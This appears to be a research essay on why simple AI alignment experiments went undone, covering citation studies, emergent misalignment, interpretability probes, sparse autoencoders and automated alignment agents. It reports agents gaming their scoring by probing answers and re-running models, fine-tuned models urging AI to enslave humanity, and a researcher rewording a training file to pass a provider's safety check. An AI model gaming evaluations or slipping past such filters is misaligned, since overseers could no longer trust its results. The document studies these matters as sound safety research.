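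So a field can be right to ignore nearly everything it ignores and still be late to recognize a few per cent of its best work. A researcher can usually assume that an ignored paper picked at random deserves to be ignored, but that assumption is unreliable when she has a specific reason to think the paper is good.

All these studies measure importance by citations, so they count a valuable paper that nobody ever used as unimportant. The claim that nearly all significant research gets early recognition therefore excludes the worst failures of recognition by definition. Nobody knows how many of these failures there are. The never-cited papers presumably include some good ideas and many more bad ones, and researchers can't distinguish them by citation counts.

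### Waiting for a tool or another field

Many sleeping beauties gained attention when people in a different field found a use for them. Ke and colleagues looked at the 1,000 papers with the highest scores and classified each citation by the subject of the journal it came from. For about 80% of these papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject. Ordinary papers typically got a much smaller share of their citations from other subjects.

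A 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary described a small social network and attracted little notice for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's network to test a method for finding communities within networks, and the network became a standard test case. The paper became valuable because network science came to need an example. Anthropologists had not misjudged it by the standards of their own field.

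Other papers were rarely cited until new equipment made them useful. In 1951 Thomas Anderson published a way of drying specimens for the electron microscope without flattening them. He recalled that everyone in the field knew of the method, because he had shown striking pictures at meetings in the US and Europe. But it caught on only after scanning electron microscopes became practical in the 1960s, and the paper's annual citations first passed ten in its nineteenth year. Most of this delay came before the new microscopes made the method useful, so counting from 1951 makes the field look slower than it was.

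Researchers proposed the existence of inhibin, a hormone from the testes and ovaries, in 1923 and named it in 1932. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, people lost interest, and a later reviewer described 1940 to 1965 as a period of denial that the hormone existed. Direct evidence then accumulated, and by the late 1970s research on it was growing quickly. The failed attempts were openly known and still misled the field for decades, so a rumour that someone tried an experiment and found nothing should carry even less weight.

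Some of the delayed work had practical uses. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) found that patents cited 16% of the 389 physics sleeping beauties he studied, compared with about 4% of papers in general. For engineering and computer science, the share was 29%. The comparison favours sleeping beauties because he selected papers that later became fairly well cited, and such papers are probably more likely to be cited in patents whether or not they were neglected at first.

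Van Raan also found that the average time before a patent first cited one of these papers seemed to fall by about five years between the papers of the early 1980s and those of the early 1990s. This may not mean that science is getting better at noticing such work, because his patent records ended in about 2013. A paper from 1981 had more than thirty years to receive its first patent citation, while a paper from 1993 had only twenty, so the longest waits are missing from the newer group. Van Raan advised caution because the times varied so much.

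### Making the same discovery twice

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that several people usually make a discovery at about the same time. If so, no good experiment should stay undone for long. In 1961 he assembled 264 cases of *simultaneous discovery*, and he argued that most discoveries would have more than one discoverer if news of the first success did not stop the others. Familiar examples are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both worked out.

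A collection of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody has made yet. People can also duplicate some work while leaving equally good ideas untried, as in Gabrovski's model.

Researchers can count cases of duplicated work in structural biology because biologists who work out a protein's structure must deposit it in a public database, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either knew of the other's result. These races involved about 5% of all projects between 1999 and 2017. The true share of duplicated work is higher, because some teams must have given up earlier when a rival published. But even in a secretive field with clearly defined problems, most teams that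 finished a structure had no rival finishing the same one at about the same time.

Losing also did less harm than expected. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, whereas the biologists in Hill and Stein's survey expected 59% fewer. They put their chance of publishing at all after losing at 67%, but about 85% of losing teams published. The outcomes were somewhat unfair to obscure teams and beginners. When a well-known team beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46%. After losing, beginners received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for experienced scientists.

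A student who drops an experiment because another group may be working on it is probably overestimating both the risk of being scooped and the damage it would do, though she has more to lose than her supervisor. Structural biology may not be typical, since each protein has one correct structure and a second paper on it adds little. Two alignment teams that fine-tune different models on different data would learn more from each other's results than two groups solving the same protein.

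*Rediscovery* means finding again what is already in print. For example, in 1986 the physicist Larry Romans published a model in supergravity, a theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity. Nobody else cited it for ten years. Then Joseph Polchinski came upon the same phenomenon, and one of his colleagues remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Romans's paper, which might otherwise have stayed unnoticed, received 64 citations in the next four years.

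The rediscoverer can also get most of the credit. In 1946 Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M.J. Brock published a test for an enzyme in blood. Just before publication, they learned that two Japanese chemists had already used the same chemical for the same purpose. They published anyway because their procedure was simpler and their journal had more readers. By 1988 their paper had over 2,200 citations, while the two earlier papers, both in German, had 66 and fewer than 50.

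Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition is itself an example of it. Mir and Ausloos found that the essay received only ten citations from other people up to 2004. It was cited more often after van Raan's paper, which did not cite it, and by 2025 its beauty coefficient was about 145 to 160. Mir and Ausloos think the vivid name "sleeping beauty" helped van Raan succeed where Garfield had not. Garfield's essay is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria but not by Garfield's own, partly because he cited it so often himself.

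In other cases, the two halves of a discovery have been published separately, but nobody has combined them. The information scientist Don Swanson called this *undiscovered public knowledge* in 1986. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some researchers had reported that patients with the syndrome tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, and others had reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no one who had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help.

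This was an undone experiment in the strict sense, since doctors had the patients, the oil and the means of measuring the effect. In 1989, three years after Swanson's article, a small controlled trial reported that fish oil delayed the attacks in patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. The timing doesn't prove that Swanson prompted the trial. The people who knew about fish oil were reading different journals from the people who knew about Raynaud's syndrome, and nothing suggests that doctors had avoided the experiment because they thought someone had already done it.

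AI researchers may be prone to the same problem, because they mostly cite recent work. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed about 300,000 preprints and found that the average age of the references in AI papers roughly halved between 2013 and 2022, to less than seven years. They attribute this to the speed of the field rather than carelessness, and most of the relevant work in a fast-moving field is new. Still, relying on recent work makes it easier to miss a twenty-year-old method from statistics or psychology.

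### From ignored papers to undone experiments

Sleeping beauties are an imperfect guide to undone alignment experiments because their delay came after the work had been done and published. An undone experiment has no paper for anyone to find. The figure of one in 2,700 therefore can't serve as the chance that an untried alignment experiment is worth running.

If scientists can overlook a published result, they can presumably also overlook an experiment that no one has run. But researchers have more to gain from a new experiment, because they can keep the credit for it. Someone who revives an old paper must share the credit with its author, as Polchinski did with Romans. Researchers may therefore be quicker to run obvious experiments than to reread old papers.

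The long delays do not carry over directly to alignment either, because the language models that alignment researchers study are only a few years old, and no experiment on them can have gone undone for half a century. Alignment results could be forgotten by the 2050s, as the error-correcting codes were in the 1960s, but that example is little evidence of how long a simple experiment goes undone today.

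Genetics is a closer comparison, because many genes have hardly been studied. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and most research concentrates on about 2,000 of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that 27% of all protein-coding genes had never been the main subject of a paper.

They tried to predict how many papers had been written about each gene from 430 of its chemical, physical and biological properties, such as its length and how much of its product ordinary tissues contain. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Just 15 properties did nearly as well as all 430, and most of them had made a gene easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Adding the number of papers on the equivalent genes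 in other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for about half of the literature in 2015. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait, but they received about thirteen times as much attention. Scientists therefore favoured familiar genes by much more than the difference in importance would explain.

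For 83% of the genes without a paper of their own, data already existed that could help someone plan an experiment, so a lack of tools no longer explains the gap. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the current rate, scientists would need at least another five decades to study every gene properly.

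In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, Richardson et al. report that about 44% of the genes associated with Alzheimer's disease have never appeared in the title or summary of a paper. They suggest that scientists may see well-studied genes as safer to study or more likely to lead to a prominent publication, or may lack the tools to study the others. These genes had already appeared in experimental results, but as the paper's title suggests, many are dropped between the experiment and the write-up, when researchers choose which findings to feature.

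A mistaken belief that someone has already done the work is unlikely to explain why these genes are neglected. Public databases link each gene to the papers that mention it, so a geneticist can check in a few minutes whether anyone has studied it. Stoeger and colleagues list many possible reasons for the neglect, including grants, training, the supply of laboratory materials and the career risk for junior scientists, but not the belief that others have already studied these genes. They recommend stable, long-term funding for people who work on the unknown.

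Alignment has no such catalogue, so a false belief that an experiment has already been done could last longer there and do more harm. But geneticists have been able to see which genes lack papers since the early 2000s, and that alone has not persuaded many of them to study different genes.

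## How long simple alignment experiments waited to be run

There is no catalogue of undone alignment experiments, so the best substitute is to take simple ones that people eventually ran and work out how long each had been possible. For each experiment, the relevant questions are when it became feasible, when someone first reported it, what explains the gap, and whether there is evidence that anyone assumed it had already been done.

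### Insecure code

The insecure-code experiment is the best documented. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

The team also asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and one suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*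 (2025).

The team also trained a "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests. Like the controls with secure code and with users who asked for insecure code, it did not become misaligned in the same way. The insecure-code models, unlike the jailbroken one, usually still refused openly harmful requests.

The experiment needed a fairly strong model. Misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, were less frequent in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, and did not appear in the smaller GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for answers in the form of code. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023 and GPT-4o from August 2024. The team first reported its result in February 2025, about 18 months after the first date and six months after the second.

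Even the longer figure may be too short. Other researchers later produced the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Someone who happened to choose that material could have found the effect in weaker models, but nobody knew that in advance.

Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding" and explains why in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. In October 2024 his team submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, then decided to strengthen it with more experiments. They had earlier tried to test whether a model trained to write insecure code could report doing so, but OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file. Betley removed examples with suspicious variable names, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest would look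 to a layman, and searched for the loosest cut-off that would get the file accepted.

While trying out the resulting model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. He still doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. The model gave itself a much lower score than the original model had. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a co-author and his wife, suggested testing this by asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some rewording got a clearly misaligned answer.

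The final wording of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early versions were similar, someone who asked ten times would have had a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter file check would probably have hidden it. Betley suspects that other people come very close to interesting results but miss them.

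If he had given up when OpenAI rejected the file, the attempt would have been an unreported failure that showed nothing about whether the idea worked.

### What experts expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, asking how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list of possibilities that included the real ones. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, reported that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary written soon afterwards, quotes his remarks alongside those of people who called the result obvious after seeing it.

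Evans later called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. A survey that small can't represent the whole field, but its respondents made their predictions before they knew the result, so their surprise is better evidence than anyone's later claim to have expected it.

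*Nature*'s referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one calls it very surprising that training a model on insecure code made it hostile towards people. Another argues that this follows from a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training could easily undo refusal everywhere. That explanation fits the jailbroken models better than the insecure-code models, which mostly kept refusing.

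People who are highly surprised by a result probably did not think someone had already found it. They could still have believed that someone had tried something similar and seen nothing, but the survey, as Evans describes it, did not cover that possibility. A more ordinary explanation is that researchers have little reason to run an experiment they expect to show nothing, if they think of it at all. Earlier work on harmful fine-tuning had mostly measured whether the fine-tuned model would obey harmful requests, not how it would answer a bored user looking for something to do.

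By the end of June 2025, four months after the result came out, several teams had published new training sets and partial explanations. *On Emergent Misalignment* also lists nine further experiments to try, and gives priority to testing a base model, which its developer has not yet trained to act as an assistant. Betley and colleagues had done this by the time of the *Nature* paper, and the base model became misaligned too. The teams that used medical and financial advice covered another suggestion, to train on some other narrow kind of bad behaviour. This matches the view that researchers soon run the obvious follow-ups to a well-known result, even when only an accident led to the original experiment.

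### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the second case, researchers had tried a simple experiment and reported that it failed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board. The model learned to predict a legal next move, and its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

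The team then used probes to test whether the model's activations contained the board position. A linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate never fell below 20%, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

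This mattered well beyond Othello, because the model looked like a counterexample to the idea that neural networks store information in nearly linear form.

In March 2023, Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the probe had been trained on the wrong distinction. While examining single neurons, he noticed that some were active on every other move. The model plays both sides, so the useful distinction is between the current player's discs and the opponent's. Probes he trained separately on black's turns and white's turns were almost perfect.

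A simplified example shows why the original labels failed. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 when a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and a white disc does the reverse. Both average out to zero over a whole game, so no single set of weights can separate black from white. Empty squares remain easy to recognise, which is probably why the failed probe still did better than guessing.

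Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later measured the difference. A linear probe was at most 75.0% accurate with black and white as labels, but 99.6% accurate with "mine" and "yours". The neural-network probe had reached 98.7% with the old labels. They also checked that the model used this information, by adding a direction to its activations to flip a disc. Judged by the altered board, the model's predictions of legal moves averaged 0.10 errors per position with this change and 2.72 without it.

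The wait was about five months from the first paper's release in October 2022, and Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over a weekend. He could work that fast because Li's team had published its model, data and code. The wait was also short partly because some people doubted the negative result. Nanda's best guess had been that there was an underlying linear representation of something simpler. He learned afterwards that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had predicted the same in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, who had thought the representation was truly non-linear.

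Of these cases, this one comes closest to researchers believing that someone had already done the work, and that belief was partly true. A team had fitted a linear probe to this model and correctly reported the result for the labels they used. A researcher who read only the conclusion could reasonably have decided that linear probes weren't worth trying again. She would have had to check which labels the team had used to see what remained untested.

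There was also a wait before the first Othello experiment. In 2021, another team trained language models on chess games and showed that the models' predicted moves seemed to keep track of the board. Li and colleagues point out that this team did not examine how the models represented the board internally. Probes were already a standard tool, but the obvious next step came more than a year later.

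### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to explain a model one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In one small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

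If so, a method called dictionary learning might recover the features. It approximates each list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the principle with an earlier result for single words, in which "apple" breaks down into 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT", smaller amounts of "dessert" and "organism", and a remainder.

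Yun's team applied this to BERT in March 2021. One of the directions they found corresponded to the word "left" meaning "departed". Using that direction alone, they could identify "left" as a verb about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech (with scores of 96.5 and 96.3 out of 100). Other directions were less expected, such as one for unit conversions like "56 inches (140 cm)".

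BERT had been available since late 2018, and researchers had already applied similar methods to lists of numbers representing single words. So about two and a half years passed before someone tried them on a whole language model. Alignment researchers took little notice for another year and a half, until they needed a way to handle superposition. In September 2022, Anthropic published a study of superposition in very small networks and proposed dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with it.

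A team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried a simpler version within about three months. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that turns the activations *x* into a longer list of features and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to use only a few at once.

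Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data in which the team knew the right features. The autoencoder recovered them "contrary to some initial expectations", using a method the report calls extremely simple. The method struggled at first on real language models. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* gave more promising results for tiny models in 2023, but the team said it had had little time for the project. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that outsiders also had to write their own code to check the result, because the original code was proprietary.

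Anthropic took longer. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues write that they pursued all three approaches from the earlier study. They spent significant time trying to build models without superposition, but found that even those had neurons with mixed meanings. Standard dictionary-learning methods also had problems. A sparse autoencoder worked on a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the part they studied, after training on 8 billion sets of activations. They judged that this scale mattered a great deal. They credit the Conjecture team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

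Sparse autoencoders were first run on a language model about four years after BERT and three months after the idea was proposed. Anthropic's detailed demonstration followed ten months later. For most of the four years, researchers had no particular reason to want the result. After that, competing approaches, lack of time and real engineering work delayed it. An outsider who had heard only that the method struggled on real models might have dismissed it.

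By 2023 several groups were working on sparse autoencoders at the same time, so they can't have thought the work was finished. If anything, they knew too little about what others had done. When a second group posted its results, a reader listed half a dozen papers on sparse networks from the wider machine-learning literature. A member of the group replied that almost all of them were new to him, though he had searched for research on sparse coding and found little apart from Yun's.

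### Comparing them with simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders then became one of the most popular tools in interpretability. One proposed use was steering, or changing a model's output by strengthening a feature inside it. An obvious test is whether steering works better than asking the model for the desired output in the prompt.

Wu, Arora and colleagues published such a test, *AxBench*, in January 2025, using two open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting whether a text involved a given concept was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

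Google had released a large collection of pretrained sparse autoencoders for these models in mid-2024, so the wait was about six months. Someone with a large computing budget could have trained their own and made the comparison earlier. A researcher might easily have assumed that the people promoting a popular method had already compared it with a plain prompt, and that assumption seems more natural here than in the other cases. But no one has reported making it, and a lack of enthusiasm for testing a favourite tool against a dull alternative would have had the same effect. McGreivy and Hakim found that weak comparisons were common in research on equation solvers, where the standard methods were well known.

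### Asking for the bad behaviour

In October 2025 two teams published almost the same method, and both called it *inoculation prompting*. It is meant for training data that contains something undesirable, such as code that cheats on its tests. During training, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. When they later use the model without that instruction, it behaves badly less often than a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way. This is probably because the instruction already makes the bad examples likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

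The experiment requires only fine-tuning and one extra sentence, and outsiders could have run it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, which gives a wait of 26 months. A fairer starting date may be February 2025, when Betley's team published a control in which users asked for insecure code. Models trained on the same bad code with these requests did not become broadly misaligned, which is very close to the principle of inoculation. Turning it into a method took another eight months.

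Two teams published the idea at about the same time, which suggests that it had become fairly easy to think of by then. Neither team could have assumed that someone had already published it, or they would have had nothing to announce. The timing is weaker evidence about the preceding two years, when the idea may have occurred to nobody or to a few people who never tried it.

### Stories about AI

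Some of the text that language models learn from is about AI systems that deceive or attack people. Alignment researchers have worried for years that models trained on such text might learn to behave the same way. The most direct test is to train two models from scratch, one with more of this text than the other, but that costs far more than fine-tuning.

Cheaper experiments of a similar kind came first. In September 2023 researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, and found that the models could then act like those chatbots without having seen examples of their behavior. In January 2025 an Anthropic team further trained a model on invented documents that discussed cheating by AI systems but did not demonstrate it, and the model became more likely to cheat.

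Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%.

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues reported related experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

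Cost and access are better explanations than a lack of ideas for why the direct test took until 2026, since the underlying worry was well known. Few groups outside the large companies can train a model of that size several times, and outsiders can't retrain Claude at all. But the further-training version needed only a capable model and some invented documents, and it was probably feasible for a year or more before January 2025.

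### Research posts without replies

All of these experiments eventually attracted attention. In early 2022, someone tried to find work that had received none. The search followed a weekly call on which Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, mentioned that one of her posts had received no comments in over five weeks. The organiser of the search thought this post solved a problem that had been open for years.

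*Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* describes a search of about 200 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. To qualify, a post had to contain original research, be more than two weeks old, and have at least 20 points from readers' votes. It also had to have no comments on the forum from anyone but its author, and no links from other posts there. Several posts met these conditions.

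This is weak evidence of neglect. Two weeks is a very short time for research, and the search left out comments on LessWrong, where the same posts also appear. Its author acknowledged that readers may like a post but have nothing to add because it is straightforward. Readers can also use a result without commenting. The search also covered published work, so it can't show that any experiment was left undone.

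One reader remembered seeing Kosoy's post and wanting to study it, but the dense notation made him put it off until he forgot. He also had a new baby and a paper to revise. A separate project to review forum posts in depth had stopped because none of its researchers had enough time. Nobody who gave an explanation said they had left a post alone because they thought someone else had dealt with it.

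### The waiting times together

The table gives two waiting times where the choice of starting date makes a large difference.

| Experiment | Feasible from | First reported | Wait | Most likely cause | Evidence that anyone assumed it was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | August 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) or August 2024 (GPT-4o) | February 2025 | 18 or 6 months | Nobody thought of it; at first, no suitable model | None |
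| Linear probe for "mine" and "yours" in Othello | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months | Believed to have failed | Partial: a published test had used other labels |
| Dictionary learning on a language model | Late 2018 | March 2021 | About 2½ years | Nobody thought of it, or saw a reason to | None |
| Sparse autoencoder on a language model | Late 2018 or September 2022 | December 2022 | About 4 years or 3 months | Nobody thought of it, or saw a reason to | None |
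| Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines | Mid-2024 | January 2025 | About 6 months | Unclear | None, though it would have been a natural assumption |
| Inoculation prompting | August 2023 or February 2025 | October 2025 | 26 or 8 months | Nobody thought of it | None |
| Further training on text about AI misbehaviour | During 2023 | January 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Idea known; limited access and too few people | None |

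The most common cause of delay here is that nobody thought of the experiment. This is also the hardest cause to confirm, because people who have an idea and drop it rarely tell anyone. The survey and Betley's account both support it in the insecure-code case. In the other cases, the evidence is mainly that there is no sign of an earlier failure or a missing tool.

The remedies differ too. Someone who believes a method has failed needs to see exactly what the earlier team tried, which is how Nanda found the mistake in the labels. If researchers lack access to a suitable model, a company has to give them access or someone has to release an open model.

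The last column is less informative than it looks because nearly all the accounts come from people who ran the experiments, so the assumption did not stop them. A researcher who thought of training on insecure code in 2023, but didn't try it because she decided that OpenAI must have done so, would not appear in this record. Finding researchers like her would require asking a large number of people whether they had considered the experiment before it appeared and why they had not run it. Evans's team surveyed the right people, but asked about their expectations.

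These cases also cannot show how often researchers miss good experiments, because they were selected for having worked and become well known. A different set of successes could give much longer or shorter waits. Measuring how often good experiments are missed would require listing feasible experiments before anyone knew which were valuable, then running them all, including the ones that look pointless.

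## What automated searches have found

AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments in a few days and record the ones that fail. Because the number of attempts is known, researchers can calculate how often an untried idea is an improvement. This tests a field's efficiency more directly than a list of past successes does.

Suppose an agent tries 200 ideas that nobody has reported trying, and two of them beat the best published method. About 1% of such ideas would then be improvements. A researcher who tried 20 of them would have an 18% chance of finding at least one improvement, so finding none would be understandable. If 30 of the 200 beat the published method, she would have a 96% chance, and it would be fair to ask why nobody had looked. This calculation assumes that the agent is no better than she is at choosing ideas and carrying them out, which may well be false.

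An *automated alignment researcher* is an agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments by itself. Two 2026 studies on Anthropic's alignment blog compare such agents with people.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues built their agents because they had too few researchers. In April they tested the agents on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. The teacher, a model with half a billion parameters, judged which of two chatbot answers was better and made many mistakes. The student, with four billion parameters, had to learn from those judgements without copying the mistakes.

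The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

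The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, and most of the ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then continues on all of them with smaller adjustments. The researchers' own four methods included training on the teacher's confident answers, so this improvement was a small change to something they had already tuned. A training run took less than two hours, so a person could have tried it in a day. This is the best example in either study of a simple experiment that people had left undone. Another method scored 0.93, but few people would call it simple, because it combined 16 separately trained students and searched through random changes to their weights.

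The comparison with the two authors is less impressive than the scores suggest. At eight hours a day, they would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods instead of inventing new ones. They had also built the test themselves, so nobody else had tried to raise the score. Their score of 0.23 shows what two people achieved in a week, but it is much weaker evidence of what the field had overlooked since a 2023 paper introduced the problem.

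The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Some changed single answers and watched the score to work out which were correct. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new material. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other worked only on mathematics. When the team applied one of the top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough. Until someone gets the idea to work, there is no evidence that Anthropic had been missing a useful improvement to its commercial models.

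### Thirty human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with a larger group of people. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

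The study scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. It combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

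The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas an agent could read its score, change something and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. If all the ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four about one, so the agents would usually win even if their ideas were no better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

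Some of the agents' advantage could also be luck in the scoring. The study found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two-thirds of these cases the agent had re-run the same model to try for a higher score. But luck can't explain all the improvement. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

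The training that produced those gains also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The tests were too small for drops of this size to disqualify a method.

The team deliberately had the agents work on small models with plenty of room to improve. Few people have a reason to spend weeks making a model with two billion parameters less sycophantic, so large gains in such models are weak evidence that researchers had overlooked something important.

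The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. This result would be expected if easy gains are scarcer where people have already worked hard, but the agent was also at a disadvantage because it could only create training data, not change the training method.

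### Old methods, tried many times

Most of the agents' methods were not new. For sycophancy, 98% of them followed one approach from 2023, which trains a model on examples of answers that don't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used a standard technique that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The agents started from a survey of published work that other agents had compiled. When Chen and colleagues removed this survey in a single test run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%.

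For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. The human proposal cites an earlier study that used a similar method against sycophancy in the same model.

For these failures, the undone work was mostly adapting a known method to a particular model. Researchers had published the method, but nobody had made 150 attempts to get the most out of it. It seems more likely that researchers lacked the labour, or any reason to do the work, than that they overlooked simple ideas.

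One smaller experiment points the other way. For sycophancy and power seeking, the team ran an extra agent restricted to methods that a language model judged new enough. It scored at least as well as the ordinary agents, although in a separate audit the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These are only two cases, but they suggest that less familiar methods can work about as well as popular ones, and that the agents would not have found them without being required to try something new.

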